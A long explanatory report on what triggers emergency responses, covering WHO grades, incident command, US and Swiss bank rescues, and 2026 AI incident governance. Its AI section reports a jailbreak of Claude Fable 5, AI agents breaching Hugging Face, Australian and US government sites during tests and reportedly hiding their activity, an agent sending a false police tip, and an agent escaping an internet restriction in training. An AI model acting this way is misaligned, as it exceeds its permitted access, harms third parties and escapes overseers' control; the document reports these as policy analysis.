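A WHO grade measures how much work the WHO has to do, not how dangerous the event is, so the published grades do not serve as the intermediate alert that member states rejected. An outbreak in a country with strong hospitals may carry a high risk and still need little from the WHO. But for serious infectious emergencies, the people on the grading call must also advise the Director-General on whether the event may be a PHEIC, so a high grade can lead to an earlier public alarm.

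A WHO grade lapses after six months unless the organisation extends it or a wider UN emergency mechanism is still active. The payments company should make it hard to lower the level while the fault may return, but someone should have to justify continuing an emergency that ties up staff and money for months.

### Does the structure save time?

In a 2001 study of a fire department, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts found that incident command was more flexible than its hierarchy suggests. Officers expanded or shrank the structure and moved people between roles. They also let the person with the most relevant expertise make a decision, even if someone else was more senior. But these were trained firefighters responding to the kind of event they handled every week.

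The system works less well among strangers. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre examined nine disasters where the federal government had sent urban search-and-rescue teams. The system worked best when its users already formed a community, the tasks were routine to them and few new groups or ways of working emerged during the response. They concluded that the federal plan to use it for every kind of disaster would probably not work as intended.

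Donald Moynihan's *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009) reaches a compatible conclusion from several American crises. The organisation chart showed one hierarchy, but the response was a network of agencies that shared authority and sometimes fought over it. Trust between their staff helped the agencies coordinate where formal command could not. This makes joint exercises important, because they let staff build that trust before a crisis.

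There is still little research on the system. The few studies Jensen found in a review suggested that the system "may be limited in its usefulness". Chang (2017), in *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system*, attributes the conflicting assessments to disagreement about what the system is and differences in the scale of disasters and in how well agencies put it into practice. Some of the research measures things other than speed, such as how satisfied staff are with their system, which is one of the questions in *Emergency incident management*.

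A few activation times are available:

| Incident | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | First customer errors to incident call | 7 minutes |
| Cloudflare, June 2025 | First declaration to top priority | 29 minutes |
| Ebola in Uganda, 2026 | Laboratory confirmation to incident commander | Within 3 hours |
| COVID-19, 2020 | WHO learning of the cases to incident team | 1 day |
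| SolarWinds, 2020 | Public disclosure to announcement of a coordination group | 3 days |

All five are quick compared with the weeks or months that many declarations take, but they don't show that the structure caused the speed. None is compared with a similar incident handled without the structure, and organisations are more likely to publish times that make them look good. Such comparisons are now hard to find in the United States, where nearly every agency has to use incident command. Researchers could instead run the same exercise with two sets of agencies and give only one set assigned roles and severity levels. This would show how long people take to find out who is in charge, though it would not reproduce the fear of blame that delays real decisions.

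### Decisions a commander cannot make

Standing crisis structures speed up decisions that leaders have already delegated. The payments commander could stop all payments at 02:26 because the company had given her that power beforehand. Without it, she would have needed executive approval, and two executives who disagreed could have kept her waiting all night.

The cyber coordination group has the same limit. It brings agencies together, but each keeps control of its own staff and equipment, so an agency head who objects to a plan can refuse to take part unless someone more senior intervenes. Similarly, in a natural disaster, a county's incident commander can direct debris trucks but cannot issue a presidential disaster declaration.

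After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush asked Louisiana's governor to accept a single commander for federal troops and the state's National Guard. She refused because she wanted to keep control of the Guard. Incident command could not settle the dispute because both leaders had a legal claim to authority and neither worked for the other.

Leaders can delegate more decisions in advance, but they will probably keep the ones where a mistake would do the most damage. For those, they can still agree beforehand on a default action to take while they debate. In Valencia, such a rule could have required a phone alert advising people to stay off the roads as soon as Cecopi met, while officials went on debating confinement.

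## How do financial authorities decide on a rescue within a weekend?

Leaders rarely delegate the decision to rescue a bank, because a guarantee can cost billions and anger voters. The most senior officials have to meet and agree on a rescue themselves. In the United States, they have done this several times between a Friday and a Monday, because they could not wait longer during a bank run.

### Why a run has to end by Monday

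A bank's depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but the bank puts most of it into loans and bonds that take years to pay out. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 billion and has $10 billion in cash and $95 billion in loans and bonds. Given time, it can pay everyone. If it has to sell the loans and bonds this week at 85 per cent of their value, it raises about $81 billion. Even with its cash, it can't pay the last $9 billion of deposits. A customer who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first, even if they think the bank is sound.

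In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees deposits up to $250,000, so most households have no reason to join a run, but a company with millions in its account does.

A bank run pauses when banks and markets close on Friday. Officials then have until Monday morning, or until Sunday evening New York time, when Asian markets open. If they let that deadline pass, they have in effect decided to let the bank fail, whereas a WHO Director-General can put off convening a committee for months without visibly deciding anything. The weekend pause may become less dependable because the US central bank's instant payment service has moved money day and night since 2023, though with a cap on each transfer.

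### The two US triggers

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lend in "unusual and exigent" circumstances to firms that can't normally borrow from it. In 2008, five members of its Board of Governors had to agree, and the regional Reserve Bank making the loan had to be satisfied with the security. The law makes an exception when fewer than five are available, which allowed four governors to approve the March 2008 loan for the investment bank Bear Stearns while the fifth was travelling.

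When the FDIC takes over a failed bank, it normally has to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, and it may not protect uninsured deposits if that would add to the fund's losses. The systemic risk exception, which dates from 1991, lifts these restrictions. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, sets out the steps for using the exception, and the Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* gives the current rules for section 13(3).

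| | Section 13(3) | Systemic risk exception |
|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Emergency loans | Help beyond the cheapest way of winding up a bank |
| Who votes | Five Federal Reserve governors | Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's |
| Who else must agree | The Treasury Secretary | The Treasury Secretary, who decides after consulting the president |
| Condition | Unusual and exigent circumstances | The cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and the help would reduce that harm |
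| Main limit since 2010 | Only programmes open to a broad group of firms | Only banks that the FDIC has already taken over |

The FDIC's board has five seats and the Federal Reserve's has seven, so at most 12 people vote on the exception. Neither trigger has a numerical threshold.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG

The investment bank Lehman Brothers reported assets of about $600 billion in August 2008. It relied on very short loans backed by securities. Its lenders had always renewed these loans, but in the week of 8 September they stopped, and by Friday 12 September Lehman had almost no cash. It would default as soon as it opened on Monday.

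| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 12 September, evening | The heads of the largest Wall Street firms meet at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, wants a rescue without public money |
| Saturday | Bankers examine Lehman's worst assets while the British bank Barclays negotiates to buy the rest |
| Sunday | The sale collapses because British regulators want Barclays' shareholders to vote on it first |
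| Sunday afternoon | The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, tells Lehman to file for bankruptcy by midnight |
| Monday, 1:45 a.m. | Lehman files |
| Tuesday 16 September, evening | The Federal Reserve announces a loan of up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG |

The officials easily got people together, but they had no other buyer for Lehman, and organising the shareholder vote would have taken a month or two. A loan from the Federal Reserve could have kept the bank open in the meantime. The officials also had no legal procedure for winding up an investment bank outside the bankruptcy courts.

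AIG received such a loan a day after Lehman's bankruptcy. It had sold insurance against losses on mortgage securities, and when rating agencies downgraded it on Monday, its customers demanded cash it didn't have. In return for the loan, the government took a stake of nearly 80 per cent. By Tuesday the officials had also seen the market reaction to Lehman's failure, including a run on money market funds, which many savers had considered as safe as cash.

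### Did the Federal Reserve lack the power to save Lehman?

Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, later argued that he could not legally have rescued Lehman. He said that its collateral "fell well short" of what it needed to borrow, and he told a commission of inquiry in 2010 that the only way to save the firm was "by breaking the law". Timothy Geithner, who headed the New York Fed, and the Federal Reserve's senior lawyers have taken the same position.

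The economist Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, disputes this. Even after realistic reductions in the value of its property investments, he puts Lehman's assets at about $570 billion, roughly equal to what it owed. But $115 billion of its debt wasn't due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded payment at once, Lehman would have had to borrow:

$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion

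Lehman could have offered all $570 billion of its assets as security, but a lender who valued them 20 per cent lower would have found no surplus, and nobody could be sure that week what they would fetch. Ball makes a stronger case with a more realistic scenario, in which he estimates that $88 billion would have kept Lehman open for weeks or months. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets of a kind the Federal Reserve was already accepting from investment banks. Those assets would have had to lose a third of their value before they fell short.

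The evidence is better for Ball's other claim, that the law was not the reason officials refused the loan. The records from before the bankruptcy contain little discussion of Lehman's collateral and none of legal limits on lending. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the authorities had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare. He has since said he regrets not being more straightforward. When the commission asked him how large the shortfall in collateral was, he didn't give a figure. Officials might have discussed the law without writing it down, but Baxter himself testified that a loan to Lehman's parent company "was never seriously considered".

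The Federal Reserve also refused to let Lehman's London subsidiary borrow from its lending programme for investment banks. A week later it let the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch borrow from it. The Fed's loan to AIG was arguably riskier than a loan to Lehman would have been, because the collateral included shares in insurance companies that were not publicly traded.

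Ball concludes that Paulson decided against rescuing Lehman, though he had no authority over the Federal Reserve's loans. Ball also concludes that Paulson was worried about political opposition to bailouts and underestimated the damage Lehman's failure would cause. The law required only that the security for a loan satisfy the lender, so officials could lend to AIG quickly. This vague standard also made it easy for them to present their refusal to help Lehman as legally required.

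### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was the 16th-largest US bank and mostly served technology companies. About 88 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose.

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. On Thursday its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, according to American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* (2023). Many had the same investors and followed each other on social media, so they rushed to withdraw at the same time. Managers expected requests for more than $100 billion on Friday, which together with Thursday's would have taken about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits.

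The Federal Reserve's review of SVB's failure compares the run on the bank with two in 2008. Wachovia lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16, or a little over $1 billion a day each. SVB lost deposits more than 30 times as fast.

California's regulator closed SVB on Friday without waiting for the end of the business day. At first, the FDIC moved only the insured deposits to a new bank, which left many companies unsure whether they could pay their staff.

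Over the weekend, officials at the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and a third bank regulator contacted other banks and collected data on withdrawals as they happened. Several banks with large uninsured deposits had struggled to pay customers on Friday. The Treasury spoke to asset managers and venture capital firms, and learned of runs at more banks. On Sunday, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, the 29th-largest. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve voted unanimously for the systemic risk exception, and the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, invoked it for Signature and Silicon Valley Bank after consulting the president.

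That evening the authorities announced that every depositor would have access to their money on Monday. The Federal Reserve also used section 13(3) to create the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered banks loans of up to a year so that they wouldn't have to sell bonds at a loss. The Treasury backed it with $25 billion.

GAO found that withdrawals from smaller banks slowed within a week and stabilised the week after. It concluded that the FDIC's action probably helped, but that nobody can separate its effect from the effect of the lending programme announced the same day. But investors' fear of defaults at regional banks kept rising until the end of March, and First Republic Bank failed on 1 May.

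### The warnings before the run

The Federal Reserve, whose officials agreed on a rescue in two days, had known about SVB's weaknesses for well over a year. According to its own account of its supervision, it had sent the bank's parent company 54 formal criticisms since 2019. When SVB failed, 31 were still open, about three times as many as at similar banks.

In November 2021 examiners found six faults in how Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) managed its cash, but staff wondered whether they could reasonably lower its rating when it had been rated "satisfactory" only that July. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. These failures broke a regulation and should have led to an order to fix the problem immediately, but supervisors treated them as an operational matter.

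Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's internal watchdog, confirms that supervisors first downgraded Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in August 2022. They then spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement that would have required SVB to improve, and the bank failed before they delivered it. They also planned to downgrade SVB for its exposure to interest rates, but this too came too late. The Board of Governors had discussed the effect of rising rates on banks, including SVB, on 14 February 2023.

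In its review, the Federal Reserve blames a culture of consensus in which supervisors kept collecting evidence. The San Francisco Reserve Bank had the authority to change SVB's ratings, but its staff usually sought agreement from Washington first. They had no deadline for deciding, and they would have been responsible for a downgrade that proved unnecessary.

The review is an institution's judgement of itself, made after the bank had failed. It doesn't show how many other banks survived despite long lists of criticisms. It also attributes the failure partly to the looser rules that followed a 2018 law, though American Action Forum rejects those rules as a cause. But SVB was such an outlier that its supervisors had reason to treat it differently even without hindsight.

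Regulators did have a trigger that doesn't depend on consensus. Since 1991, they have had to intervene as a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had the highest capital rating, partly because the rules let it leave out most of the fall in its bonds' value. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had recommended adding triggers not based on capital. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that regulators had considered the idea but not adopted it by the time SVB failed. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) again called for faster escalation.

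### Credit Suisse, a week later

Customers withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs from Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, in late 2022. On Wednesday 15 March 2023, the bank's largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and its share price plunged. The Swiss central bank offered support that evening, and Credit Suisse said it would borrow up to 50 billion francs, but the run continued.

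By Sunday evening UBS, the larger Swiss bank, had agreed under heavy government pressure to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. Using its constitutional power to issue emergency decrees, the government let the merger go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders, the requirement that had stopped Barclays from buying Lehman. It also authorised the central bank to lend far more, partly with a government guarantee. The government had been planning a permanent law on such guarantees for a year, but parliament had not yet passed it.

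The haste led to political and legal problems. In April the lower house of parliament voted against the guarantees, but the government had already committed the money, so the vote had no effect. As part of the deal, the financial regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the cancellation lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the regulator appealed.

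### Why the authorities could move so quickly

In March 2023 the US authorities needed only a few votes to approve a rescue, from people who already worked together. They already had the powers they needed, and neither the FDIC nor the Federal Reserve had to ask Congress for money. The danger was easy to see because banks could count withdrawals in dollars by the hour, whereas gathering evidence of a famine takes months of surveys.

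Financial authorities without ready money may have to wait for the legislature, as the Treasury did after Lehman failed. On 20 September 2008 it asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill nine days later, share prices fell sharply, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. Thirteen days is fast for a legislature, but a run like SVB's would have been over within two.

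Lehman shows that meeting quickly doesn't guarantee a rescue. Officials met on a Friday evening with a known deadline, visible losses and, if Ball is right, enough legal authority. By Sunday they had decided not to lend.

### The cost of rescues

The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) warns that broad emergency powers may give policymakers "itchy trigger fingers". It argues that two mid-sized banks posed little risk to the economy on their own, and that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals. By its count, officials have invoked the systemic risk exception six times, but in three of those cases, including Wachovia, they never gave the help they had approved.

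The FDIC expects protecting the uninsured depositors of SVB and Signature to cost $16.7 billion. GAO's 2024 report puts the total cost of the two failures at about $22.5 billion. The FDIC is recovering the $16.7 billion by charging 110 other banks that had no part in causing the failures.

The rescue may do more harm later. Companies with millions in one bank have less reason to check how it's run if they expect the government to protect them, a problem called moral hazard. The rescue didn't save SVB's shareholders or lenders, so those at other banks still have something to lose. But few people had thought that banks of this size were too important to fail, and customers of similar banks may now expect the same treatment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that President Biden spoke as if all bank deposits were safe, although the exception covered only two banks. If officials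 had stressed how narrow it was, they might have restarted the runs they wanted to stop.

Congress has limited these powers after officials used them. In 2008–09 officials stretched the systemic risk exception to cover guarantee programmes for healthy banks, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act confined it to banks the FDIC has taken over. The same act ended section 13(3) loans designed for a single firm, so the Federal Reserve could not repeat its loan to AIG in the same form. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new limits did not prevent the Federal Reserve from lending aggressively during the COVID-19 pandemic or in 2023. The limits may matter more if the next danger comes from one large company outside banking.

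The latest change came in a housing bill that became law without the president's signature on 11 July 2026. When officials invoke the exception, the failed bank's regulator must report to Congress within 90 days, with its examination records and an assessment of its own shortcomings, and GAO must carry out a broader review. Lawyers disagree about when these requirements begin. *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, 2026) gives 7 January 2027, while Orrick's *21st Century ROAD to Housing bill becomes law without president’s signature* (2026) reports that most of the law applied at once. The January date is when the law's ban on house purchases by large investors starts, so it may not apply to the banking section.

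The new reports can't slow a rescue, because they are due after it. They might make supervisors escalate sooner, since a file full of unresolved criticisms would now reach Congress within three months. But the reports are required only if officials use the exception, so a supervisor who ignored warnings would not face the same scrutiny if the bank failed and officials did not use the exception.

Another proposal, the *Least Cost Exception Act*, a bill introduced in Congress in December 2025, would let the FDIC depart from the cheapest method of resolving a failed bank to avoid making the very largest banks even larger. This would give the FDIC another option on a Sunday night when one of those banks is the highest bidder.

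## What sets off a government response to an AI emergency today?

US law sets out who may rescue a failing bank and on what conditions. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI emergencies, so when the government wanted to restrict two AI models in June 2026, it used export controls. California, New York and the European Union have laws that make AI companies report dangerous incidents, but only the EU law expressly lets a regulator have a model taken off the market.

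### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which went to fewer users, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Both could find software weaknesses that hackers might exploit, and Fable 5's safeguards were meant to limit that use.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a way to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) describes an ultimatum to Anthropic, followed by frantic calls in which the company argued that other available models could do the same things. Officials were not persuaded. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter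 from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter came less than a day after Amazon's call. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the way Anthropic had responded to the problem. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that the demonstration the company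 had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

These accounts are compatible, but the timing suggests that the calls at least prompted the decision. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in private that it needs a licence to export something. It was not legally an emergency order. The government could have tried to use its emergency economic powers instead, but the essay considers those an even weaker basis. The Commerce Department relied on a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to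 Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply that rule to every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised companies for years that using software over the internet was not an export. A customer sued on 23 June.

In practice the letter worked much like an emergency order. One department acted within hours, and Kessler said it did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licences. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

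Commerce acted quickly but without a clear condition for stepping in, so another developer can't tell from the Fable 5 case how serious a jailbreak has to be before Commerce sends a letter. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

### Who has to be told, and how soon?

The Commerce Department learned of the jailbreak because Amazon chose to call. Reporting laws instead require the developer to notify the government. The table covers the three main laws.

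| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| What to report | "Critical safety incidents" | Largely the same incidents | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
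| How soon | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Power to act | Fines for breaking the law | Fines for breaking the law | Fines, and the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it defines four kinds of critical incident. Three require actual harm: a catastrophe, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury. Stealing a model's weights is therefore not a reportable incident until someone is hurt. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke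 this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets earlier triggers and firmer deadlines. A company that signs must submit a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

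Even in the EU, a report does not automatically trigger action. The Commission has to decide whether the danger justifies restricting a model, and the Act sets no deadline for that decision. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive a report within 24 hours, but SB 53 gives it no power to order the company to stop. It can alert others who do have powers, such as the police, but none of those powers was designed for this purpose.

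### How long the 2026 incidents took

In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were built on models from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and were supposed to be taking part in an internal test. OpenAI's August 2026 report dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions another OpenAI agent that breached a government health data portal in Australia.

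Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). It disclosed more cases in October, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. One model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website when it should have been filling in a practice form. Another had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

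A dash in the table marks a date missing from these accounts.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Authority or victim notified | Public disclosure | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | — | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 5 days; 10 days |
| Australian health portal | — | — | — | — | — |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | — | — | 30 July | At least 3 months from the first |
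| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May to August | — | — | October | At least 4 months from the first |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | October | At least 2 months |

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip and then no more than about two weeks to tell the police. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would not cover those two months, but the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks would, because its first seven days run from the start of the event.

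Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. A developer can't report an incident it doesn't know its systems caused, so regulators also need a way to hear from victims. The laws might not have covered the incident anyway. Nobody was hurt. The agents reportedly tried to conceal their activity, but SB 53 exempts certain tests, and lawyers could argue over whether the concealment happened during one.

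OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to cut back some of their work after these incidents. On 7 August, 18 days after tracing the intrusion to its agents, OpenAI announced that it had paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra where that work didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. On 18 August, 29 days after tracing the intrusion, it said it had stopped one type of training for two weeks, Axios reported. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published 32 days after its July disclosure, describes a halt to outside cybersecurity tests and a pause of several weeks in riskier kinds of training. Both companies may have stopped work before they announced it, so these day counts are upper limits on how long they took to act.

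OpenAI's next pause may have been quicker. On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, which would make the delay much longer than five days.

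### Washington's reporting plans

Federal policy was still mostly voluntary at the start of December 2026. An executive order of 2 June lets developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. In late September, six technology companies signed a White House accord in which they promised to work with independent auditors and to stop their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

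President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's new term for AI, on 4 October. The Force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to make recommendations, or until 1 February 2027 if the count started that day. It soon told developers to disclose incidents immediately. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting in mid-October, so the instruction probably wasn't based on a specific law. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is designing the process for companies to follow.

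Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that same month. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that it wasn't told to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. It also covers near-misses and sets up channels for reporting both. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident. The jailbreak that alarmed officials in June would not count, because the guidance excludes cases where a person with hostile aims directs the model. The Force's work is broader and includes jailbreaks.

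The guidance asks companies to preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen controls before they restart a system. Hoefer points out that a frank report of this kind could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. A company that fears this may write less or report later, as governments have delayed reporting outbreaks for fear of travel bans. GovAI, a think tank, recommends finding ways to encourage early and candid reports.

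Congress may replace some of these arrangements. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require incident reports and outside audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties in these areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. It also describes a new House caucus on AI safety that plans to act as a "rapid-response body" after incidents, though a caucus can only advise.

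### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their own models and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so.

According to Anadolu, the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) specifies that the revenue must come from the previous year. Read literally, this requirement could exclude a model in its first year, such as Fable 5 three days after its release, unless officials treated it as the same system as its predecessors.

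The secretary could act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. One trigger is harm, with a threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct by an AI system. Others depend only on the system's behaviour, such as:

- sabotaging an instruction to shut down
- hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring
- changing its own safety restrictions without permission
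- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

Counting deaths would delay the harm trigger, just as it delays famine findings. The behavioural triggers could work before anyone is hurt, but most of the evidence for them would be in the company's records. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so the secretary might learn of a dangerous system two weeks after its developer did.

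An order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The secretary might first tell a company to limit access, reduce the system's computing power or disable one ability, and order a full shutdown only if that was not enough. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could then inspect its work. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court in Washington, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

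Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions instead of just answering questions, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to stop one that goes wrong. Several AI safety groups support the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and he expects companies to do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety. He also fears that American developers would fall behind foreign ones, and that a government able to shut down an information technology could use that power to suppress speech.

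Thierer's doubt about speed is reasonable, especially given the 15-day reporting limit. Also, a developer can shut down a model on its own machines but not a stolen copy running elsewhere. Thierer's warning about abuse is serious too, but the government has already forced a worldwide shutdown with a private letter. The bill would at least set written conditions for a shutdown and provide a route to court, though Commerce could still send such letters unless Congress also limited its export powers.

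The bill would probably not have applied to the incident that inspired it. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave). The intrusion began in such a test, and one of the models was unreleased. Without the exemption, a company could face a shutdown order every time a test found a fault, which would discourage testing. The exemption makes less sense once a system has left the test and entered somebody else's computers.

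On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If that fails, he could reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority, where he will hold the party's fourth-highest post. It would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

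### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September 2026 that they would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the two governments discussed an emergency channel in 2023, but talks in Switzerland the next year went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and wanted to discuss export controls. Alarm in both capitals over an earlier version of Anthropic's Mythos revived the idea in the spring of 2026.

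In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said a direct alert channel between the US and China would let either country promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November that the channel was still under development.

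The governments have yet to say which incidents would count, and experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce far more messages, most of them about minor events. Technical staff could sort these, as duty officers did with the thousands of routine missile alerts in 1979 and 1980, and pass on only the serious ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

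It is also unclear who would answer a message. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, either in its existing AI safety institutions or in new bodies. "Promptly" could mean an hour or a month, and each government announced the channel in a single sentence that gives no deadline. A cyberattack can spread in minutes, so officials may have to send a first message before they know whose system is responsible or whether the behaviour was intended.

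Triolo adds that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule. Even with one, the government could only pass on incidents that someone had noticed. If the model that contacted the Philadelphia police in July had instead disrupted a Chinese hospital, and Anthropic had taken as long to notice, the US government could not have learned of it from the company until late September.

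## What could serve as a trigger for a rapid acceleration of AI?

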